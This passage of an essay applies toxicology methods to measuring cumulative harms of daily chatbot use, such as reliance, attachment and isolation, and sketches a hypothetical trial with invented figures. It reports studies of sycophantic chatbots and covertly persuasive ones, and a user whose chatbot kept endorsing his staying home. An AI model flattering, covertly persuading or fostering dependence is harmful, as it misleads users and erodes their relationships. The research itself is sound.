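Toxicologists split the path from dose to harm into two parts. *Extrapolating from acute to chronic toxicity in vitro* (Macko, Palosaari and Whelan, 2021) describes toxicokinetics as what the body does to the chemical, and toxicodynamics as what the chemical does to the body. Toxicokinetics covers how the body absorbs the chemical, moves it around, breaks it down and gets rid of it. Toxicodynamics covers what happens once the chemical reaches its target, including damage and repair.

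Effects can build up through kinetics, as when cadmium accumulates because the kidneys retain it. They can also build up through dynamics. The pesticide rotenone binds permanently to a protein that cells need to produce energy, so the number of disabled proteins grows for as long as new rotenone arrives. When Macko and colleagues exposed liver cells to rotenone, no cells died for about 20 hours, probably because they could use other sources of energy for a while. With a disinfectant whose effects do not reinforce each other, cells stopped dying after about 20 hours, although the chemical was still present.

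A history with a chatbot is also stored in two places, the system and the person. The system has a context window, which is the text a model can take into account when it writes a reply, and many products also save notes for later conversations. The person keeps beliefs, habits and relationships. This does not match the toxicologists' division exactly, because the system's store is outside the body. The system's store changes the next dose. For example, a chatbot with notes on a user's divorce will write that user different replies. The user's beliefs, habits and relationships change how they respond, even to identical replies.

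Users can delete saved memory in seconds, but Martin's invitations would not come back if he closed his account. Both stores can also carry over to a new product. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) asked people who already used AI to bring a "handoff document" from their previous chatbot so that the new one could take over their preferences. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that people's view of their own AI companion strongly predicted how they saw an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. Earlier companionship may have shaped how they saw the unfamiliar chatbot, but some people may be inclined to see any chatbot as a companion.

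An experiment could separate the part of an effect that is stored in the chatbot's saved memory from the part that is stored in the users themselves. After a month, researchers could erase the saved memory of a random half of the users and let everyone continue. If the effect fell only in that half, the part that disappeared depended on the saved memory, and any part that remained was in the users.

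### How much a fading effect can accumulate

Pharmacologists have a formula for simple build-up. Suppose one dose has an effect of size E, the effect halves every h days, and a new dose comes every τ days. When the next dose arrives, the fraction of the old effect that remains is

r = 2^(−τ/h)

Just after the second dose the total effect is E + Er, and just after the third it is E + Er + Er². After n doses it is

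S = E(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

Multiplying both sides by r shifts every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original line cancels everything except the first term and the last, which leaves S(1 − r) = E(1 − r^n), or

S = E × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

As the doses continue, r^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a ceiling of E/(1 − r). *Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics* (Yousef, Yáñez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary drug, "Canadamycin". Each injection raises the level in the blood by 20 milligrams per litre, and a quarter of the drug in the blood is left when the next injection is due. The level is 20 after the first injection, 25 after the second and 26.25 after the third, and levels off just below 27.

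For someone who uses a chatbot once a day, the total effect depends heavily on the half-life. The table gives this total as a multiple of the effect of a single session.

| Half-life of the effect | 7 sessions | 20 sessions | 28 sessions | 90 sessions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 2 days | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 14 days | 6.1 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 20.7 |

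If the effect halves every six hours, researchers can learn nearly everything from a single-session test, as long as effects simply add up. If it halves every two weeks, a one-point shift, which most single-session trials would be too small to detect, could grow to about 20 points. An effect that never fades (r = 1) has no ceiling, and its total after n sessions is n times the effect of one session.

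A study has to run for about five half-lives for the effect to reach 97% of its ceiling. A four-week trial is therefore long enough for half-lives of up to about five and a half days. If the half-life were 14 days, the effect would reach three quarters of its ceiling by the end of the trial, and if it were 90 days, about a fifth. Making the chatbot warmer wouldn't shorten the time needed, because in this model a stronger dose raises the ceiling but doesn't change how long the effect takes to approach it.

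Testers can learn more by measuring an effect just before a conversation as well as just after it. An effect with a six-hour half-life has almost disappeared by the next day. With a 14-day half-life and months of use, the score before a conversation is nearly as high as the score after it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a four-week study that tested how well people could spot false claims without help. Their accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points per step when measured just after they used a chatbot, but by only 3.5 points when measured beforehand. The researchers attribute the steeper fall at least partly to short-lived dependence or tiredness. Testing people only after they used the chatbot would therefore have overstated the lasting change.

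### Nobody knows the half-life

All these half-lives are hypothetical. Some studies have followed people after one or two conversations, mostly to see whether a change of opinion lasts, but their results do not give a consistent rate of decay.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36 to 42% of a conversation's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again after a median of ten months and found that an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, about a seventh. The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly, because if it kept shrinking by the same fraction each day as in the first month, it would have a half-life of 20 to 24 days and practically nothing would remain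 after ten months. However, the studies used different models and issues, so this could be a coincidence.

If part of an effect fades quickly and part fades slowly, the slow part matters most for long-term use. Suppose a session has an effect of 1 point, of which 0.9 halves every two days and 0.1 halves every 90 days. A week later, less than a fifth of a point is left, and most researchers would conclude that the effect had gone. But under daily use, the quick part levels off at about 3 points, while the slow part climbs to about 13 over more than a year.

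Other studies found no fading. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, one dialogue made participants more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The gain was just as large two weeks later, though the margin of error allows for a loss of almost half. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue for stricter or more lenient moral judgements. They report that the shifts in participants' judgements grew over two weeks. But only 47 people came back, and the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation, so the safer reading is that the shifts lasted.

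These are opinions and judgements, often ones that a chatbot was meant to change. Loneliness, attachment and reliance may fade at quite different rates, or not fade on their own. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) recommends measuring persistence directly instead of inferring it from a test taken straight after the interaction. The design of a safety study should therefore not assume a decay rate.

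### Adding up single sessions

Even a long-lasting effect may not accumulate. If an argument changes someone's mind on Monday, hearing it again on Tuesday may not change it any further. The formula assumes that every dose acts as if it were the first, which pharmacologists call superposition. They can check this by adding up the fading effects of single doses and comparing the sum with the effect of repeated doses.

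The epilepsy drug carbamazepine fails the check because it speeds up its own breakdown. Yousef and colleagues cite a study in which repeated doses produced only 53.9% of the predicted concentration. The heart drug verapamil fails in the opposite direction. The liver normally destroys much of each dose before it reaches the rest of the body, but repeated doses exceed the liver's capacity to do this, and exposure per dose rises to about two and a half times that of the first dose.

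The same comparison would work for a chatbot. In the invented trial near the start, one conversation raised reliance by 5 points that evening, and 2 of those points remained 27 days later. If effects simply added up, 28 daily conversations would raise reliance by at least 59 points (5 from the latest and at least 2 from each of the 27 before it). With a constant half-life, the total would be about 92 points, which would take the average from 20 to 112 on a scale that ends at 100. But daily users scored only 13 points higher than people who had no conversations. Later conversations must have added much less than the first, which is habituation. There is still a cumulative effect of 8 points, because habituation slows the build-up but doesn't always prevent it.

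If repeated sessions had a larger effect than the sum of the single-session effects, that would suggest sensitisation. It would not prove that the person had become more sensitive, because a chatbot with saved memory might have become more persuasive as it collected notes. A delayed effect can also look like an excess if researchers stop following the single-session group too soon. An effect smaller than the sum may only mean that many people have reached the top of the scale.

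The test also needs a very precise estimate of the single-session effect. If researchers overestimate the remaining effect of each conversation by half a point, the sum over 27 earlier conversations is 13.5 points too high. To get a precise enough estimate, they would need a large single-session group, measured at several delays.

### One long session or many short ones

Haber's rule gives a simpler prediction about how exposure adds up. Fritz Haber, a German chemist who led research on gas warfare, used it to compare how poisonous different gases were:

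C × t = k

where C is the concentration, t is how long an animal has to breathe the gas to die, and k is a constant for each gas. In the data that Witschi reproduces, phosgene killed cats in three minutes at 500 milligrams per cubic metre and in sixty minutes at 25. Both products are 1,500. Hydrocyanic acid, which the body can detoxify, broke the rule. Two minutes at 500 milligrams killed a cat (a product of 1,000), but another cat survived three hours at 125 (a product of 22,500).

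Ten Berge and colleagues (1986) re-examined older experiments on industrial gases in *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases*. They found that a modified formula often predicted deaths very well where Haber's did not:

C^n × t = k

According to the National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001), the exponent n ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 across about 20 chemicals. Haber's rule is the case where n = 1. When n is greater than 1, a short, concentrated exposure does more harm than a long, weak one with the same product of concentration and time.

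Before testing either formula on chatbots, a researcher has to decide what C and t stand for. For example, one user might talk for 120 minutes on a single day and another for 12 minutes a day over ten days, with equally warm replies. If C is minutes of conversation per day and t is the number of days, Haber's rule gives 120 for both users and predicts the same effect. With n = 2, the result is 14,400 for the long session and 1,440 for the short ones, so the long session should have the larger effect. With n = 0.8, the figures are 46 and 73, so the short sessions should have the larger effect. But if C is the warmth of the replies and t is total minutes, the formula predicts the same effect for both users whatever n is.

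Neither formula allows for recovery between sessions. With recovery, which pattern looks worse can depend on the day of measurement. Suppose the effect is proportional to minutes and halves every two days. The long session's effect starts at 120 units but falls to about 5 by day 10. By then, the combined effect of the ten short sessions has reached about 40.

Macko and colleagues explain why exposure time matters for some poisons and not for others. If both the chemical's contact with its target and the resulting damage are reversible, the effect depends only on concentration. If one of them is irreversible, the effect grows with concentration multiplied by time (C × t), and if both are, it grows with the square of the time. In chatbot use, a shift in a user's opinion that fades after each conversation would be close to the reversible case, while the loss of friends who have stopped calling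 would be closer to the irreversible one.

Studying irreversible effects at realistic doses also takes a long time. Witschi describes an experiment in which rats ate butter yellow, a dye that causes liver cancer. Tumours appeared after 34 days at 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and after 350 days at 15 milligrams. The total dose was about the same in both cases. A 90-day study at the lower dose would have found no tumours, although the dye was doing damage from the beginning.

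Velez and colleagues come closest to comparing weak, repeated exposure to a chatbot with one strong exposure. For eight weeks, their chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. The difference is weak evidence that concentrated doses do more, because the quiet arguments were passing remarks that appeared in only two or three conversations per person on average, and 40% of the group never received one. The effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys, but after five weeks only a third of the group had received any dose.

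The experiment shows how hard it is to deliver this kind of persuasion in ordinary use, but it cannot show whether the effects of repeated doses add up. To test that, researchers would have to give both groups the same total number of minutes with the same chatbot, spread those minutes differently, and measure both groups on several days. A third group with a single short session would also help, because it would give researchers the effect of one dose to compare with the effect of repeated doses.

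## A repeated-dose study for a chatbot

To compare spread-out use with concentrated use, researchers need groups of people who differ only in how much and when they talk to the chatbot. Toxicologists have grouped animals this way for decades, and the OECD publishes the designs as guidelines. The four-week chatbot study below is only an illustration and borrows from these guidelines and from the rules for early drug trials.

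### How toxicologists build the study

The shortest design is guideline 407, the OECD's *Repeated Dose 28-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025). Researchers take young, healthy rats of similar weight and give them at least five days to get used to the laboratory. They randomly assign the rats to a control group or one of at least three dose groups, with at least five males and five females per group. The rats get their dose daily for 28 days.

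The control rats get the same handling as the other rats. If the others receive the chemical in oil through a stomach tube, the controls receive plain oil through a tube, in the largest volume that any group gets. Otherwise, the stress of the tube could be mistaken for an effect of the chemical.

The highest dose should cause toxic effects, but not death or severe suffering, and the lowest should ideally cause no adverse effect. Spacing the doses two- to fourfold apart usually works well. Observers examine every rat before the first dose and at least weekly afterwards, preferably without knowing which dose it gets. The OECD also suggests a recovery group of ten extra rats at the highest dose and ten extra controls. Researchers keep both groups for at least 14 days after dosing stops to see whether the damage heals, persists or appears late.

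The OECD's guideline 408, *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025), and guideline 452, *Chronic Toxicity Studies* (2018), follow the same plan over longer periods.

| | 407 | 408 | 452 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of dosing | 28 days | At least 90 days | Normally 12 months |
| Minimum number of rats per dose | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Minimum number of doses, besides the control | 3 | 3 | 3 |
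| Follow-up of the recovery group | At least 14 days | Depends on the effects | 4 weeks to a third of the study's length |

Toxicologists run the shorter studies first and use the results to choose doses for the longer ones. The OECD chose 12 months for the chronic study because that is long enough for cumulative toxicity to appear before old age confounds the results. Researchers test blood from the same rats at 3, 6 and 12 months to see when a change begins.

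If a chemical spoils the taste of the feed, the rats eat less and may lose weight from hunger alone. In its longer guidelines, the OECD therefore suggests a "pair-fed" control group, which gets clean feed but only as much as the dosed rats eat. Chatbot studies have a similar problem, because time with a chatbot replaces some other activity, and losing that activity may have an effect of its own.

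### Single doses before repeated doses

Researchers who test a new drug on people traditionally begin with a single ascending dose trial. One small group takes one dose, the next group takes one larger dose, and so on. In the multiple ascending dose trial that follows, each group takes its dose repeatedly. In its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), the European Medicines Agency asks researchers to use the single-dose results to decide how often and how long people can take the drug, with particular attention to whether it could accumulate. Within each group, one person normally takes the drug first, and the others wait until researchers have reviewed what happened.

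A French trial of an experimental painkiller showed that a drug can be dangerous in repeated doses even when single doses are safe. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016) reports that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, or up to 20 mg a day for ten days, without a severe adverse event. Six more people then started taking 50 mg a day, half the largest single dose. From the fifth day, three of the four whose data the article covers developed a severe brain disorder, and one of them became brain dead.

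Nobody expects a chatbot to injure people like this, but it makes sense to follow the same order. A chatbot study could start with single sessions, then move to one session a day, and test hours of use in one day only after reviewers have seen the earlier results.

### Five groups for four weeks

In the illustration, researchers randomly assign adults to five groups. All sessions last ten minutes and use the same version of the same chatbot. Because a company may change its product within four weeks, the researchers should keep a frozen copy of the model, just as toxicologists keep a sample of the rats' feed until they have finished their report. The last column gives each group's invented average score for reliance on the chatbot, from 0 to 100, on the evening of the last Friday. Groups C, E and L have the same scores as the matching groups in the invented trial near the start.

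| Group | Conversations | Average reliance |
|---|---|---|
| C (control) | None | 20 |
| E (early) | One, on the first Monday | 22 |
| L (late) | One, on the last Friday | 25 |
| R (repeated) | One every weekday, 20 in all | 31 |
| M (massed) | Ten on the last Thursday, ten on the last Friday | 28 |

Four subtractions then answer four different questions.

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
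|---|---|---|
| L − C | 5 | The acute effect of one session |
| E − C | 2 | What is left of one session almost four weeks later |
| R − L | 6 | The effect of a history of 19 earlier sessions |
| R − M | 3 | Whether it matters how the 200 minutes are spaced |

R − C is 11 points, which again combines the acute effect with the effect of history. Another chatbot could produce the same 11 points with a different split between the two. If L had scored 30, one conversation would have produced nearly the whole effect, and a single-session trial could have detected it. If L had scored 21, ten of the 11 points would have come from history, and a single-session trial would have detected almost nothing. The remedies would also differ. In the first case, the developer would have to change what happens in a conversation. In the second, every conversation might look fine, and the developer might have to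 consider how often people come back.

Researchers who use R − L assume that the last session affects experienced users as much as newcomers. They can check this by telling a random half of R to skip that session. Suppose those who skip it score 28. The last session then adds only 3 points for experienced users, compared with 5 for newcomers, so people have partly got used to it. The effect of earlier sessions is 8 points (28 − 20) in people who have not just used the chatbot and 6 points (R − L) in people who have.

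E − C may often be close to zero. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) cites a study of 12 digital single-session treatments for depression, in which nearly all helped at first but only two still had an effect after four weeks. A single measurement at the end also cannot show how quickly the effect faded. So researchers should measure E right after its session, then after one day, three days, one week and two weeks, and again on the last Friday. Comparing E each time with people who have not used the chatbot gives the decay curve, which the superposition test requires. C, L and M can serve as controls for most of this curve, since nobody in L or M uses the chatbot before the last two days.

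R − M is harder to interpret, because all of M's sessions are recent, while the effects of most of R's have had time to fade. If the effects of sessions only added up and faded, M would score higher than R that evening. In the invented results R scores higher, which suggests that daily use has an effect that the same number of minutes packed into two days does not, such as forming a habit. If M had scored higher, researchers would have to measure both groups again later. M's members also spend 100 minutes a day with the chatbot, so they may simply be tired or bored.

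For the recovery group, researchers randomly select part of R and follow it for four more weeks without the chatbot. They also need to follow part of C, because moods change over eight weeks anyway. If R's score falls back to C's, the effect was reversible.

The design tests only one intensity, which is a large gap by toxicology's standards. Using three levels of warmth in R and leaving the other groups unchanged would make seven groups. But L and M would then match only one of those levels, and a full set of comparisons at every level would take 13 groups (one C and three each of the others).

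Kirk and colleagues ran a single-session study alongside their four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, which comes fairly close to part of this design. But they did not randomise people between the two studies, so a difference in results may be due to differences between their participants.

### How many people it takes

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect the study must be able to detect. Researchers usually express this effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores differ. If scores on the reliance scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 4 points.

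An effect of that size is realistic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people discussed personal problems with a chatbot for three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, and those who used a neutral one rated it at 5.70, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

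For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm (counting errors in both directions), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 393 people per group when the two constants are not rounded. Halving the effect makes the number four times as large.

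| Effect to detect | People per group | Five groups | Recruits if 10% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 393 | 1,965 | 2,185 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 7,850 | 8,725 |
| A difference of 0.2 between two differences | 785 | 3,925 | 4,365 |

The last row applies to questions such as whether the final session affects experienced users less than newcomers. The answer combines the chance errors of four averages instead of two, so each group has to be twice as large. If half of R skips the last session, each half needs 785 people.

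A study with ten rats per dose would reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Toxicologists can work with such small groups because their rats come from one strain and have the same food, light and temperature, and because the highest dose is meant to be toxic. People who volunteer for a chatbot study differ in nearly every way, and an ordinary dose may affect them only slightly.

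With 393 people per group, the study would probably detect the invented acute effect (0.25 standard deviations) and the effect of history (0.3). But it would have only a 29% chance of detecting the 2 points that remain in E, so a null result there would be weak evidence against persistence. Each estimate on the decay curve could be off by 0.11 standard deviations in either direction, even with the three control groups combined. That is too imprecise for the superposition test, so researchers who want to run it should make E much larger than the other groups.

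If researchers account for each person's score before the study, and that score has a correlation of 0.7 with the final one, they need only about half as many people. Making four comparisons increases the chance of a false alarm. Lowering the permitted risk for each from 5% to 1.25% to compensate would raise the group size from 393 to 558. If only 200 people from R and 200 from C enter the recovery phase, researchers can reliably detect a remaining effect only if it is at least about 0.28 standard deviations.

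### Placebos, questionnaires and drop-out

Control rats can be given plain oil, but every chatbot conversation has some content. A more neutral chatbot can serve as the control for a sycophantic one without participants knowing which they have, as in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. But people in a group without a chatbot will notice that they have none, and disappointment may lower their mood if they had hoped for one. Members of R may have read that chatbots make people dependent and then look for signs of dependence in themselves.

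Researchers can reduce this problem by telling everyone truthfully that the timing and number of their sessions will vary, and by offering C a session after the study. People in C, L and M then could not tell which group they are in until the last two days. Interviewers who do not know a person's group can assess outcomes such as sleep and time with friends. Another control group could spend the same ten minutes a day reading or doing puzzles, like the pair-fed rats that eat less but get no chemical.

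Researchers would also find it hard to keep a control group away from chatbots. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a survey in which more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day. If half of C used a similar chatbot at home as much as R used the study's, the difference between the groups would shrink by half, and the study would need four times as many people to detect it. Researchers could recruit only people who do not use chatbots, but the results might not apply to people who do. Otherwise, they should at least record outside use in every group and describe C as "no study chatbot".

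Questionnaires are part of the exposure too. Someone who is asked every Friday whether they feel lonely may begin to think about it more. *Tailored to you* reports that participants in every experimental group felt closer to their chatbot over successive sessions. Repeated use may explain this, but so may repeatedly answering the same questions. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, while the others also answered questions after every session and every week. Any difference between them could come partly from the questions. The trial's main comparison, between sycophantic and neutral chatbots, does not have this weakness.

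In the five-group study, everyone should get the same questionnaires on the same days. To find out whether the questions themselves have an effect, researchers could give a random subset of group C only the first and last questionnaires.

Drop-out can make a chatbot seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the chatbot does not affect loneliness, and the average loneliness score is 50 in both R and C. If 15% of R leave and their average is 70, the average of those who stay is about 46.5. If the people who leave C are no lonelier than the rest, C stays at 50. The chatbot then seems to have reduced loneliness by 3.5 points, nearly the 4 points that the study was designed to detect.

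Drop-out in real trials has been moderate but sometimes uneven between groups. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who began the daily sessions reached the end, while 86.5% of the single-session participants came back a month later. The daily participants had regular contact and bonuses for completing weeks, so the single-session participants may have had less reason to return. E would probably have the same problem, so researchers should contact and pay its members throughout. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people with a chatbot failed to finish all 12 sessions, and 10% of those without one failed to complete both surveys. The paper reports no significant difference in drop-out between conditions, but its figures fit a test with three groups, which suggests that it compared only the three chatbot groups.

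The best protection against bias from dropout is to keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot and to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to. Statistical corrections can help with answers that are still missing, but they depend on assumptions, commonly that people who left resemble those with similar earlier answers who stayed. This assumption fails if someone leaves because of a terrible week that they never reported.

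A longer study would lose many more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and only 439 of 1,182 answered again after about a year. A paid trial might keep more people than a survey, but at the same return rate, the five-group study would have to recruit about 5,300 people to end up with 393 per group.

### When to stop

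The European Medicines Agency wants separate stopping rules for one person, a group, the next increase in dose and the whole trial. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious reaction that may be due to the drug, or after two severe but non-serious reactions in the same group. Researchers must state in advance, in the protocol, whether a stop is final or temporary.

The rule for one person is easy to adapt to a chatbot study. Anyone who reports suicidal thoughts, hardly sleeps for several nights, or becomes convinced of something plainly false should stop using the chatbot and hear from a clinician that day. The rule for the whole trial is harder to adapt because early drug trials closely supervise a few dozen participants, while this study has 2,185 people living at home. If one person in 200 has a serious mental-health crisis in any four-week period, about 11 participants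 will have one even if the chatbot is harmless, so a trial that ended at the first crisis would almost never finish.

A more workable rule would be to pause new sessions after any crisis that might be connected with the chatbot and have an independent committee examine the transcripts. The committee would also know which group each participant is in, and could end the trial if crises were clearly more common among people with more exposure. It should include experts from outside the study, which the agency recommends considering for drug trials.

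Staggering the start would also help. The first 50 people in R could finish all four weeks before the others begin. Drug researchers often wait only days between groups, but the agency warns that a reaction may appear after they have decided to raise the dose, and a chatbot's effects may take weeks to appear. M should start last, because its members get ten times as much in a day as anyone else.

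Even a trial that ends without a crisis can't rule out rare harm. If none of 393 people in a group has a breakdown, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 130. For a product with millions of users, that would mean thousands of breakdowns.

### Is it right to run such a trial?

Toxicologists choose a top dose that makes rats ill, and at the end of the study they kill the rats and examine their organs. No ethics committee would let researchers look for harm in people this way. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate even to search for the highest tolerable dose in healthy volunteers. A chatbot trial therefore has to stay within the doses people already get in ordinary life, which makes harm harder to detect.

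The main argument for running the trial is that people are already exposed. Millions talk to chatbots for more than ten minutes a day with no one checking on them, whereas participants would have a clinician to call and could leave at any time. Without such trials, the public's exposure will continue with no control group for comparison. But wide use of a product doesn't make it acceptable to assign it to someone it may harm. Many participants would use the chatbot only because researchers asked them to, and the researchers would be responsible for what followed.

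The argument for the trial seems stronger for ten minutes a day with an ordinary chatbot than for a chatbot that researchers have made worse on purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which people had done or were considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and some participants discussed it with a chatbot instructed to agree. A university ethics board approved the study, and the choice of topics made scientific sense, since flattery matters most when someone is about to make a mistake. But these were real friendships, and a participant who ended one after three weeks of encouragement might not get it back. Researchers who use this method should at least tell participants afterwards what the chatbot was doing, soon enough for them to reconsider.

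Consent is also difficult, because people who know that a study is about dependence may watch themselves for it. Researchers can describe the possible risks, including attachment, without saying which one they expect or in which group. They should exclude people with a history of psychosis or recent suicidal thoughts. This protects those most likely to be harmed, but the trial then can't show whether the chatbot is safe for them. For people who already use a chatbot heavily, it may be more ethical to assign some to use it less.

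Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. They also provided weekly debriefs and, at the end, information about relationships with AI. Participants pressed the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they enjoyed the study. This is good evidence that the conversations caused little immediate distress. But Martin would never have pressed the button either, because he felt relieved every time the chatbot told him it was fine to stay at home. To detect slow harm, researchers have to ask people regularly about their sleep, their friends and what they have stopped doing, even when they are enjoying themselves.

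## Trials that followed people through weeks of conversations

Two trials have already run parts of the five-group design. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI by Kirk and colleagues, some people talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks (like group R), and others had one conversation and answered questions roughly a month later (like group E). In the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, some people used a chatbot for three weeks and others used none (like groups R and C). Neither trial had a group L, whose members use the chatbot only on the last day. Without that group, it is often hard to separate the effect of weeks of conversations from the effect of the most recent one.

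### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Between April and June 2025, 2,028 UK adults joined the repeated study and 1,506 others joined the single-session study. Both studies randomly assigned each participant a steering multiplier λ, a topic, and a chatbot with or without notes on earlier conversations. Half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, work and relationships. The other half debated British policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of a proposal. Each daily conversation took 5 to 10 minutes.

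The main comparison is between chatbots with λ above zero ("warm" from here on) and those with λ below zero ("cold"). After the first conversation, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session as people tired a little of the warmth, while ratings of the cold chatbots rose by 0.19 points per session. Slightly more than half of the lost advantage therefore came from people growing to like a chatbot they had found dull.

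This is good evidence that a history of use changes how people respond, because warmth was randomly assigned, both groups had the same number of conversations, and the question was the same each day. Group L would add little, since newcomers in week four have no obvious reason to judge warmth differently from newcomers in week one.

Participants found the warm chatbots no more helpful than the cold ones, on the first day or later. Developers often train models on the preferences people express after a single exchange, when warmth appeals most. In this trial, a developer relying on first-day ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold.

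Emotional topics showed a similar pattern. They began 2.7 points more engaging than political ones, but the gap shrank by 0.22 points per session and at that rate would close after about twelve sessions. Memory of earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot.

### Sadness on the last Friday

Every Friday, participants answered questions about attachment. Compared with those who had a cold chatbot, those with a warm one felt more understood by it (by 10.3 points), relied on it slightly more (2.7 points) and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things (2.5 points). They also agreed more strongly that they felt sad because the week's conversations were over (6.0 points), a feeling the researchers call separation distress.

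Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer chatbots. If the gap between warm and cold chatbots grew evenly, it widened from about 4.7 points in the first week to 7.4 in the fourth, based on the reported slopes.

But most of the rise came in the last week. On the first three Fridays, participants answered the question knowing that the chatbot would be back on Monday, but on the fourth they answered the same question when they were about to lose it permanently. Someone whose attachment had not changed since the first week could reasonably have given a higher answer then. Alternatively, attachment may have grown all along, and people may have noticed only when the end came.

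The trial can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by giving a random half of the participants a fifth week, telling that half about it before the fourth Friday, and comparing the two halves on that Friday. Group L would also help, because its members would be about to lose the chatbot too but would have had no time to get used to it.

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results with a distinction from addiction research. "Liking" is the pleasure people get from something, and "wanting" is the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. In the trial, liking for the warm chatbots fell while separation distress rose. The evidence for the fall in liking is solid, but the evidence for the rise in distress depends heavily on results from one Friday, so the other signs of wanting matter.

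### Who stayed to say goodbye

At the end of both studies, participants heard that the servers would shut down. They could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so they earned nothing extra for the time a goodbye took. In all, 44% said goodbye, and their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 among those who left.

Goodbyes were about 1.6 times as common after a month as after a single session. The paper describes them as twice as likely, but its figure of 2.02 is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. If 44% of people say goodbye after a month, the odds are 44 to 56, or 0.79. Dividing by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39 after a single session, which corresponds to about 28%.

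This is the closest the trial comes to isolating the effect of a history of use. Both groups made their choice soon after talking to the chatbot, so recency cannot explain the difference. The main weakness is that the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so comparing them cannot establish cause. The participants came from the same pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be fonder of chatbots than people who sign up for a single conversation. Those who dropped out during the month may also have been the least likely to say goodbye.

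The effect of λ within each study is more certain, because λ was randomly assigned. It affected whether people said goodbye after a month, but had no detectable effect after a single session. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm chatbots, but also fairly often to the coldest one, so the average difference between warm and cold was not significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other settings.

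### One conversation, a month later

Both studies measured a few of the same outcomes at the end of the month. The table gives the difference between randomised groups within each study, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Difference at the end of the month | Daily conversations | One conversation a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI companionship in future, warm minus cold | 5.8 | 1.3 (not significant) |
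| The same wish, emotional minus political topics | 7.5 | 2.7 (not significant) |
| Belief that AI really is conscious, warm minus cold | 4.9 | 0.9 (not significant) |

The first column minus the second includes both the cumulative effect and the effect of having had a conversation more recently. The daily users answered just after their latest conversation, while the others answered a month after their only one. In the five-group design, this comparison is R − E. In the invented example, R − E was 9 points, of which 6 came from the history of earlier sessions and 3 from the difference between a recent conversation and an old one.

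The single-session estimates are also less certain than the daily ones. Fewer people answered the follow-up, and the researchers had not asked them beforehand how likely they were to seek AI companionship, so they could not adjust for it. The true effect on that likelihood could be several points.

The second column does provide evidence on persistence. One conversation with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on these outcomes a month later. Nobody followed the daily users after they stopped, so it is unknown whether their 5.8 points would also have faded.

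By contrast, the shift from seeing the chatbot as a tool towards seeing it as a friend was already present on the first Friday and did not change significantly afterwards. Participants had had five conversations by then, so the shift may have come with the first one or built up over all five.

### Why the warmest chatbot was not the most attractive

Engagingness, attachment, the view of the chatbot as a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, they were lower. The researchers described these responses with curves of the form

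y = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

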